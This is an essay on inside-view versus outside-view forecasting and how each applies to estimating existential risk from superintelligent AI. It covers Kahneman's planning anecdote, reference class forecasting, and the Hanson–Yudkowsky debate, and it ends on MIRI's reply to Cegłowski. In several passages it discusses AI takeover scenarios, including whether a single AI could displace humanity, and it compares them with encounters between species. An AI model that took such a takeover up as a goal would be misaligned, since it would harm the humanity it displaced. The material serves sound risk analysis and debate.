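# Inside-view and outside-view reasoning about small probabilities of very large risks from superintelligent software

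## Two ways of forecasting, and the risk in dispute

People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree over which of two forecasting methods, inside-view or outside-view reasoning, to trust when estimating how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Superintelligence means software that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Some people take the outside view, judging the danger by the record of past technologies and past predictions, and find it small. Others take the inside view, reasoning from how engineers would build such software and how it would behave, and find it large. The distinction between the two methods predates this dispute and comes from the psychology of planning, where the best-known example involves a school textbook.

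In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write it. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand the ministry a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, whose own estimate fell in that range, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and he could not think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. When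 Kahneman asked how the present team compared with those, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

The two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast built from the causes, parts and steps of the particular case. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extrapolated. Fox's answer was an outside view, which treats the case as one of a class of past cases and starts from how those turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one, here the other teams that had tried to write a curriculum from scratch. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome happened, so the base rate of failure was 40 per cent. When Fox wrote down his own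 estimate, he already knew how those teams had fared but did not use that knowledge.

Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of his forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. The argument for the outside view is that if a forecaster knows only what class a case belongs to, the average for that class is the best guess. When the forecaster knows more, the average is still a sensible starting point, to be adjusted for the particulars. Someone guessing the height of a New York woman should start with the average for women in the city, and adjust upwards on hearing that her son is the starting centre of his high-school basketball team.

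Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe the general habit behind the mistake. Decision makers treat their problems as unique, neglect past statistics and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, so their forecasts are too optimistic. The forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length Kahneman and Lovallo's telling of the curriculum story. Although the people in the room had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting and none of them questioned the relevance of Fox's figures, they stopped discussing the figures.

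Plans are especially prone to this error, and *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and many other things go right. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With twenty independent disturbances, each having a 5 per cent chance, the probability that something goes wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. People are poor at estimating this probability intuitively, and planners who allow for delays tend to stay too close to their original estimate. The effect also occurs in small tasks. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites experiments in which psychology students took 55 days on average to complete an honours thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted.

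### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and the spread of outcomes in it, and then makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The fourth step is to judge how well intuitive estimates of this kind predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ that normally lies between 0 and 1. Finally the forecaster pulls the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

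corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Their example is a book that an expert expects to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where the average is 4,000. The expert believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. This proportion *p* converts to a correlation of roughly 2*p* − 1, here 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. He should forecast 4,000 for every book if his impressions carried no information, and keep his 12,000 if they were perfect.

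The formula applies to quantities such as sales and does not transfer directly to the probability of a single event, but it shows where the two views differ. Someone who trusts detailed reasoning about a case thinks ρ is high, and someone who relies on the class thinks it is low. Kahneman and Tversky recommended estimating ρ from records of past predictions and their outcomes, where such records exist. A publisher has such records, but nobody has records comparing predictions about superintelligence with what it did.

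Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, made a shorter version of the method into a budgeting tool. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the probability distribution of outcomes in that class.
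3. Compare the specific project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The exercise is worthwhile because forecasts have a bad record. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009) reports the costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten ran over budget, and the estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. In a separate sample, passenger traffic on new railways averaged 51.4 per cent below forecast. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) describes a later collection, by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries.

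In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began to require "uplifts", percentages that planners add to their cost estimates to correct for optimism. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi derived them from completed projects. The uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
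|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

A motorway with an estimated cost of £100 million therefore needs a budget of £132 million if the funder wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within it. Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 was the first project assessed with the uplifts. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts instead and calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80 per cent chance.

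Planners who depart from the class figure carry the burden of proof. Flyvbjerg allows a lower uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) similarly says that an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or come with very clear evidence of why the project is riskier or safer than the rest of its class. Much of the argument about AI is over whether people who predict catastrophe should carry the same burden.

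The evidence that reference class forecasting works is encouraging but not conclusive. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 major projects and found that the average overrun in the UK fell from 38 per cent to 5 per cent after the government made the method compulsory. British projects also beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12 per cent, while projects in the United States, where the practice had not caught on, fell short by 17 per cent. However, the 38 per cent comes from an earlier Treasury review, because the government no longer held records of the older projects. Flyvbjerg himself also raises the possibility that overruns shrink without anyone saving money, since contractors may spend a reserve simply because it is there, which brings the final cost closer to the budget.

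The wider literature also mostly favours the method. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies, and most of the head-to-head comparisons it describes find the method more accurate than conventional estimating. One exception is a study of transport projects in Iceland, which found no clear reason to switch, possibly because forecasts there were already good. Critics in the same literature attribute overruns more to complexity and ordinary error than to systematic optimism, and object that correcting forecasts from past results leaves the causes unexamined. Flyvbjerg thinks many promoters deliberately understate costs to win funding. Forecasters who work from past outcomes do not need to know whether a promoter is overoptimistic or dishonest.

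The forecaster still has to choose a reference class, and that choice can largely determine the forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a compilation of 25 project types in which the mean cost overrun ranges from 1 per cent to 238 per cent. Someone who puts a project in the wrong class will get a budget that is precise but badly wrong.

### Outcomes without precedent

Flyvbjerg, who advocates the outside view, writes that it may fail to predict extreme outcomes, "those that lie outside all historical precedents". He also grants that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He defends the method by arguing that most projects are new only to the people building them and use technology that others know well. That is a good defence for tram lines, but superintelligence would be new to everyone, so these limits matter far more there.

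Kahneman and Tversky had addressed the same objection in 1977. They agreed that their procedure would almost never predict a result beyond everything previously observed, but argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional, and that this bias is harmful in most situations. Their answer is reasonable, but it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A publisher who keeps printing for bestsellers that never come will go bankrupt, whereas an unforeseen bestseller is a pleasant surprise. With human extinction, missing the exception is the worse error, since nobody would be left to learn from it. This asymmetry is a reason to keep the forecast separate from the decision about what to do, because a forecast with the smallest average error may still be a poor guide to action. It is not evidence that the exceptional outcome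 is likely.

They also allowed that some questions, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique, with little or no relevant class data. The expert then has to rely on the particulars alone, they wrote. But they warned that knowing a case closely makes it look more unusual than it is, and suggested that changing the question can sometimes reveal a usable class. For example, one can compare the percentages by which two projects to develop novel products exceed their budgets, even though their costs may not be comparable. Informed people disagree about whether superintelligence is unique in this sense or belongs with earlier technologies or earlier predictions of doom.

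The outside view gives the gloomier forecast in planning cases such as textbooks and tunnels, but usually the more cheerful one in the AI dispute, because no past technology has driven humanity extinct. In that dispute, the alarm comes from the detailed causal story. The findings about over-optimistic planners therefore do not directly show that worried people are wrong. They are relevant to any prediction that needs a long series of steps to go as described, whether it is a story of how catastrophe unfolds or a developer's plan for preventing it.

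### Three probabilities

A superintelligent program must outperform humans across a broad range of tasks, so beating every human at chess, or even at mathematics, is not enough. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed billions would not count if civilisation recovered, but an unending global tyranny might, even if everyone survived. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. Park notes that this measure is difficult to use in planning because it gives the average result over many repetitions, and real projects seldom repeat. The same difficulty applies to extinction, which can happen only once.

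People who argue about "the risk from AI" may have any of three probabilities in mind:

- **Arrival.** The probability that superintelligence exists by a given date. Without the date the number says little, since a low probability for the next five years is compatible with a high one for the century.
- **Catastrophe given arrival.** The probability that an existential catastrophe follows if superintelligence does arrive.
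- **Making a difference.** The probability that a particular action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Suppose someone thinks superintelligent software has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some date, and a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. If a research programme would avert one in a hundred of those catastrophes, its chance of making a difference is 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. The same person could truthfully quote 10 per cent, 5 per cent or one in 2,000, and listeners might take these for three different opinions.

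Confusing these probabilities leads to mistakes because evidence about one is often of little use in estimating the others. Signs that progress is slowing lower the chance that superintelligent software will arrive by a given date, but the danger on arrival stays roughly the same, except that extra time may help people prepare. A donor can have a tiny chance of averting disaster even when the risk is large, just as a voter has a tiny chance of deciding an election even when the race is close. A large risk also does not show that any particular remedy would work.

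The dispute over the size of the risk matters because a thousandfold difference in the estimate can reverse a decision, though it need not. For example, one person might put the probability of catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in 10,000, while considering a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. If the loss is valued at $100 trillion, which is roughly one year of world output and surely too low for extinction, the measure's expected benefit is $1 trillion on the first estimate and $1 billion on the second. If the measure costs $10 billion, the first person should support it and the second should oppose it. Both should support it at $100 million, and neither should at $5 trillion. A higher value for the loss would raise both expected benefits by the same factor, and the two people would still disagree only about measures whose cost lies between those benefits.

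## Which past cases superintelligence should be compared with

Two people who take the outside view can reach very different estimates if they choose different reference classes. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued over that choice since 2005. Hanson doubts that AI will bring a sudden takeover, and Yudkowsky has long warned of one.

### The 2005 exchange

The argument began on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, shared a summary of Kahneman's work by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who warned that people absorbed in scenarios can talk themselves into far-fetched predictions. He asked whether the list's members overestimated technical change for this reason, perhaps because they imagined how each innovation would come about instead of checking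 how long similar innovations had taken.

Yudkowsky (2005), replying under the same title, said that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. The method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, as if each case were drawn blindly from the same barrel. He argued that anything looser is an analogy, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He did not claim that the inside view could date AI's arrival either, and thought anyone who tried to put a number on it was bound to fail.

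Hanson thought this standard too strict and proposed a reference class that would cover even unprecedented events. It consisted of past predictions whose makers had said that nothing similar had ever happened. A researcher could collect such predictions, count how many came true, and measure how long they took. Even someone who knew nothing else about an event said to be unprecedented could then estimate its probability from these results.

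Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had invented this class after the question had been raised, when he already had a good idea of what the data would show. He asked why Hanson didn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No existing source lists predictions of unprecedented events, so the researcher would have to decide what counts, and would most easily remember the examples that suited his thesis. In the curriculum case, by contrast, everyone in the room could see which class was relevant before Fox gave the figures.

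Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had not restricted the outside view so narrowly. They had warned that ignoring what is unique about a case can feel irresponsible even when it improves the forecast. He mainly argued that inside-view forecasts fail so regularly that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement". He compared crude outside views to simple linear models, which add up a few facts about a case and often beat expert intuition.

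That comparison supports Hanson less than it seems to. Researchers know that linear models beat experts because they have checked both against outcomes in many cases. Hanson proposed a similar check for unprecedented events but did not carry it out in the exchange. Yudkowsky's position also has a weakness. He declined to list criteria for an obvious class because he thought people would abuse them, so someone who dislikes a base rate can always say that its class is not the obvious one.

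### The reference class problem

Philosophers had identified the underlying difficulty long before this exchange. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that the problem arises when we want to assign a probability to an event that can be classified in several ways, and the probability can change with the classification. Suppose an event belongs to both class A and class B, and an outcome occurs in 1 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. Both figures may be accurate, but we still wouldn't know which one to apply to the event.

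*On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A forty-year-old man has tuberculosis, and his doctor wants to know the probability that he will die. The death rate for men of forty and the death rate for people with tuberculosis would give the doctor different answers. Reichenbach's solution was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, gives a similar rule and adds that the figure for the class should be reasonably precise.

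The rule works well if someone has counted deaths among forty-year-old men with tuberculosis. If nobody has, the rates for the two broader groups do not determine the missing rate, which could in principle be almost anything because these men may be a small part of both groups. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* points out that insurers, weather forecasters and doctors all apply frequencies to single cases, so the difficulty is practical as well as philosophical.

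The narrowest reference class for superintelligence is past superintelligences, and there are none. To get any data, a forecaster has to use a wider class, which means ignoring some feature of superintelligence. The wider class could be technologies, which ignores the software's intelligence, or a class that includes intelligent animals, which ignores that people build the software. Whichever feature the forecaster ignores, one side of the debate will think it matters most.

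A forecaster can't avoid the reference class problem by calling a probability a personal degree of belief. Hájek argues that this interpretation has its own version of the problem, as do the other main interpretations. If someone reports a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe as a personal judgment, we can still ask which comparisons led to it and why they chose those.

### An outside view that predicts upheaval

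In June 2008 Hanson offered a reference class of his own. His *Outside View of Singularity* compares the arrival of advanced AI with the few occasions on which growth abruptly became much faster, above all the transitions to farming and to industry. He calls each of these jumps a singularity. The numbers go back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, where he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He relied on population figures for most of that period, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison. His preferred model has these stages:

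| What grew | Doubling time | When this growth became dominant | Speed-up over the previous stage | Doublings during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

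The 6.3 years in the last row is the estimated time a fully industrial economy would take to double its output. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which Hanson explains by supposing that the slow transition from farming was still under way.

The forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, by speed-ups of 145 and 250 gives a new doubling time of between one and just over two weeks. Hanson estimates the date by counting doublings. Hunting and farming each gave way after seven to nine doublings, and industry has already had more than that, so a new transition looks overdue. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 popular article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson notes that if industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition comes around 2075.

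The article gives a wider range of speed-ups, from 60 to 250 times, and a new doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing the 15-year doubling time by those factors gives 3 to 13 weeks. Only the older paper's 6.3-year figure gives roughly a week to a month. The difference hardly affects the main conclusion, because an economy that doubles every 13 weeks still grows sixteenfold in a year.

An outside view need not be sceptical. A forecaster who considers only the past seventy years will expect the economy to keep growing at a few per cent a year, but one who considers the past two million years may expect the largest economic upheaval in history.

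Hanson drew a reassuring conclusion about takeover from the same class. He thought the groups that started each new kind of growth gained a smaller advantage over others each time, partly because information spread more easily and economies grew more dependent on each other. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. However, he also wrote that Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. The precedent is comforting if humans would be in the position of Britain's neighbours, but much less so if they would be the outsiders, and we cannot tell from the growth figures which is more likely.

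The class is also very small. It contains two fairly well-documented transitions and one or two that Hanson himself calls speculative, so the forecast depends heavily on how he fits the curve. He tried a simpler model that fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. With that model, the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, and the comparison with brain growth moves the end of the industrial stage to 2162.

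The growth data do not include AI, so Hanson connects it to the forecast with a separate argument about causes. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour and be made quickly in factories would affect the whole economy in a way that a better source of energy would not. This argument is inside-view reasoning, and without it the forecast would not be about AI.

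### Three rival classes

Sceptics often compare AI with other technologies that people feared, such as nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, none of which has caused human extinction. But living observers would find that record however dangerous the technologies had been, because extinction would have left no observers. Accidents that people survived are more informative, at least about smaller harms. It is also unclear which technologies to include, since many old fears have been forgotten and different historians would draw up different lists. People worried about superintelligence add that none of these technologies could make its own plans, the ability they think makes superintelligence dangerous. These cases are useful for judging how often public alarm about new inventions proves exaggerated, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when an invention can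 outthink its makers.

A second candidate is earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI, which bear on the arrival of superintelligence rather than on catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson listed booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 70s, and in the 1990s. Each time, people pointed to machines doing things they had never done before, but human-level AI did not follow. He saw no sign that the boom then under way was different. He considered AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, a large step but no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

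Three failures are weak evidence, however. If every boom had a 20 per cent chance of producing human-level AI, three failures in a row would happen about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Hanson's judgment about the current boom is also dated. One of his arguments was that experienced researchers could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real problems. Since then, general-purpose programs have learned to write software, answer questions in most academic fields and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anyone who uses this class today has to redo the 2019 comparison between the present boom and the earlier ones.

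Encounters between more and less intelligent species suggest a much darker outcome. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts in which both men discuss such encounters. Hanson writes that humans displaced chimps, just as farmers displaced hunters, but he doubts that a small team or a single AI could do the same to everyone else. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who wanted his team to use computer tools to build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never displaced anyone. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up.

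Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two successful takeovers in history, and said he did not mean farming or industry. He thought farming set too low a standard for comparison with AI. In his view, human brains succeeded where Engelbart failed because each improvement made further ones easier.

A forecaster has to decide which outcomes of these encounters count as an existential catastrophe before calculating a base rate. Chimpanzees have lost most of their territory but still exist, many other species are extinct, and chickens have become far more numerous while losing all control over their lives. The cases are also far from independent, since humans are the more intelligent party in nearly all the striking ones. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas engineers choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it. The species comparison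 shows that a large advantage in intelligence can give one group control over another's fate, but not how often that happens to the builders of the more intelligent party.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky named this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Each side answers the other's reference class with one that supports the opposite conclusion. Hanson had proposed growth transitions, and a commenter had proposed beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always failed. To show that he could do the same, Yudkowsky grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and concluded that people who expect things to carry on as before will look foolishly conservative.

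He objects that nobody can tell in advance which comparison will turn out to be right. If AI improves itself rapidly in one laboratory, people will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing much happens, they will compare it to failed prophecies. He argues that people usually pick the class that supports what they already believe, then defend it by citing the experiments that favour the outside view. But in those experiments, students predicted when they would finish their homework, and anyone could look up dozens of nearly identical cases.

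In the comments on the same post, for example, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of contact with aliens was to compare it with earlier contacts between peoples, which give reason for worry. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious outside view was not the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, since Hanson seemed to rely on something like that trend when he argued that AIs would trade with humans.

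Hanson had already answered objections of this kind in 2008, in response to Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. In it, a character named Plato argues that death must be like sleep and dismisses every difference between them as special pleading. The other character replies that detailed reasoning about something new can succeed, since engineers landed on the Moon at the first attempt by calculating how known parts would behave together. He admits that such reasoning is far less reliable when nobody understands the parts well. But he says that people who disagree about causes can at least test their claims, whereas people who each consider a different reference class "self-evident" have no way to continue.

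In his reply, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson said he had never claimed that his outside view was the only one, or that it should override every inside view. He wrote that both kinds were valuable, and typically of "roughly comparable value". He agreed that the outside view becomes less useful when people cannot agree on which cases to include. But he argued that inside views are uncertain too, because modelling an unfamiliar process means deciding which few factors matter and guessing their values. He saw no general rule that uncertainty favours the inside view.

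Hanson is right about this, and it weakens Yudkowsky's proposed alternative, *The Weak Inside View*, which uses causal reasoning to make only vague predictions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. A sharp objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post draws on the history of computing, where chip capacity had doubled every 18 to 24 months for decades. According to the objection, people who planned on faster or slower progress did badly, and those who simply followed the trend did well. Still, Hanson offers no measurement to support "roughly comparable", and the value of either method surely depends on the question, since the chip trend had dozens of data points and the class of growth transitions has at most four.

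### One name for many methods

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks the label itself has become a source of error. Outside view originally meant reference class forecasting, he argues, and the evidence for the outside view is evidence for that. In conversations about AI he has since heard people apply the term to all of the following:

- extending a trend
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
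- averaging the results of several methods
- shifting an estimate by some intuitive amount to correct for a suspected bias
- distrusting a claim because it sounds weird
- starting from a prior probability, even one that comes from intuition alone

Kokotajlo objects to how people use the term "outside view", not to these methods. Someone may say "on the outside view this is unlikely" when they only feel that the idea sounds like science fiction, and the term gives that feeling the good reputation of reference classes. He roughly estimates that only a fifth of the people who use the term have a reference class in mind. The meaning of "inside view" has broadened in the same way, and he has heard people apply both terms to the same model of AI timelines. He proposes dropping both terms and naming the actual method, so that listeners can ask, for example, which reference class the speaker used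 and why.

One reply is that most of these methods avoid detailed reasoning about causes, and that people who reason about causes in complicated matters are often overconfident. Even a loose class can then be a useful warning. For instance, some people argued that AI had just reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. But Hans Moravec had said in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that AI had recently reached insect level, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had done so in the 1970s. The repeated claims suggest that people are bad at comparing AI with insects, which is a good reason to distrust the argument but does not show when human-level AI will arrive.

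Yudkowsky doubted that changing the vocabulary would help. He predicted that people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and keep choosing classes that gave the answer they wanted. Listeners therefore need some way to check the choice of class, whatever the method is called.

### Tests for a reference class

Judging from the arguments on both sides, a reference class should meet three conditions before a forecaster treats its base rate as more than an analogy.

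1. The forecaster chose the class before knowing what it would show. The safest way is to use a list that someone else compiled for another purpose, or to write down the rule for membership before looking up any outcomes. Hanson's growth stages do fairly well here, since he published them a decade before he used them to argue against an AI takeover.
2. The new case resembles the members as closely as they resemble each other. This is Yudkowsky's condition. To apply it, a forecaster can mix the new case in with the others and ask whether a stranger would pick it out as the odd one. A motorway would pass unnoticed in a list of motorways, but superintelligence would stand out in a list of feared technologies.
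3. Different people can count the outcomes and get the same result. They need a clear rule for what belongs and a definition of the outcome, as well as enough cases that one more or fewer would not change the answer much.

A student's past homework and Flyvbjerg's railways meet all three conditions. None of the four classes considered for superintelligence meets the condition on resemblance, and the count in each depends on disputed choices. Narrower questions can have better reference classes. For example, anyone can count how often AI companies miss their announced release dates, and next year's announcements will probably resemble last year's.

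For the larger question, a forecaster can still use a reference class that fails these tests, but should give it less weight than a good one. It also helps to forecast from at least one rival class. If growth transitions and earlier AI booms give dates a century apart, the forecaster should report both, because the gap between them indicates the uncertainty better than either date alone.

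## Judging a forecast by the people who believe it

A forecaster can also build a reference class out of believers, and ask how often people with this kind of belief turned out to be right. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, a commenter called taw used this method to argue against belief in the singularity, meaning the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring. He compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and Yudkowsky answered him with the complaint about reference class tennis. Taw put the success rate of such beliefs at zero, and gave the same figure for beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. Predictions that depended on technology nobody had yet built did only slightly better, in his view. He said the forum's members could accept a very low probability, find a class in which superhuman AI looks likely, or explain why the outside view should fail on this kind of question.

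Some of them replied that farming, factories and vaccines had changed the world too. But taw was counting predictions, and farming could change the world without anyone predicting it. His count is still hard to use, because he gave no list of cases and so nobody can check his figure of zero. Like the record of feared technologies, it could also never include an extinction, since nobody would be left to record one, though it could include a predicted paradise.

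In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), the writer Ben Landau-Taylor dates popular fear of technological doom to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and civilisation survived. Fears of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming followed. Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Experts describe an extreme outcome that is possible in principle, some of them use looser arguments to suggest it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. Most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years.

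The list contains fewer clear failures than it seems to. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so nobody knows what one would do to civilisation. Landau-Taylor also credits the pollution controls that wealthy countries imposed in the 1970s. A warning that leads people to fix the problem will look like a false alarm afterwards. His history does show that the public and some experts can believe in imminent doom for decades without good grounds, but he still thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

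### Cegłowski's outside argument

In the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour, the listener cannot find a flaw in their case. However, the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski calls judging the visitors' argument the inside view and judging them by such signs the outside view. He offers objections of both kinds to the fear of superintelligence, but thinks the outside ones should make people hesitate even if they find the technical case persuasive.

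He had a reason to distrust his own sense of being persuaded. In his twenties he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night through the Vermont woods, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He found a name for the remedy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. Alexander had read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found him obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks who were just as convincing but contradicted each other, since Noah's Flood could not be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what the professors of archaeology believed.

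Cegłowski's outside objections concern the content of the belief and what it does to people. He argues that believers multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities, so that malaria, poverty and war hardly matter. They expect a being with the powers of God, which atheists can accept because the believers will build it themselves. They feel they must act now, they need money, and they have four routes to immortality, from medical nanotechnology to backups of a simulated world. Their community gives more credit to more outlandish ideas, and some of them decide that clever people should take over the world before an AI does. The industry, he argues, neglects surveillance and the other harms of the AI it already has. He compares this to the physicists at Los Alamos worrying only about igniting the atmosphere and forgetting that they were making nuclear weapons.

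The objections are jokes in part, but together with taw's they support a serious argument:

1. Beliefs in an imminent new world, brought about by a nearly all-powerful being, have almost always been false.
2. Belief in dangerous superintelligence resembles them, both in what people believe and in how they behave.
3. An outsider cannot see anything that marks this belief as an exception.
4. The probability that it is true is therefore low.

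This argument suits nearly everyone, because few people have time to study the matter. Experts also sort claims by appearance. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who receives crackpot solutions to a famous mathematical problem by email every day and would have time for nothing else if he read each one carefully.

### The reply from MIRI

In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response accepts that most people who expected the world to be transformed were wrong, and that an idea's crankish appearance is evidence against it, but denies that either point goes far toward showing the idea is false. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because many people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost, and could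 have known this only by examining the physics and engineering. Likewise, medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and the way to tell them apart is to look at the arguments and results.

The reply's sharpest objection is that arguments from appearance work equally well against true and false claims. Pointing out that a speaker is a clown counts as much against his claim that 2 + 2 = 4 as against his claim that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas a proof by contradiction works only against the false claim. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could say the same. MIRI concedes that a method that misses every "first" is acceptable where failed experiments do little harm, but that condition doesn't hold for extinction. Cegłowski's talk opens with a case that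 supports this objection better than it supports his own conclusion. The Los Alamos physicists settled the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by calculation, and studying the temperament of the person who raised it would not have helped. Cegłowski could answer that the physicists understood nuclear reactions well, and nobody understands minds that well.

The principle behind the reply is that argument screens off evidence from authority. One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability of the thing we care about. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) illustrates this with a sidewalk that is slippery only when a sprinkler has been running. The sprinkler runs for 10 per cent of the night, and when it is on there is a 90 per cent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night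 should put the chance at 9 per cent. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90 per cent, and being told that it is also night makes no difference:

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

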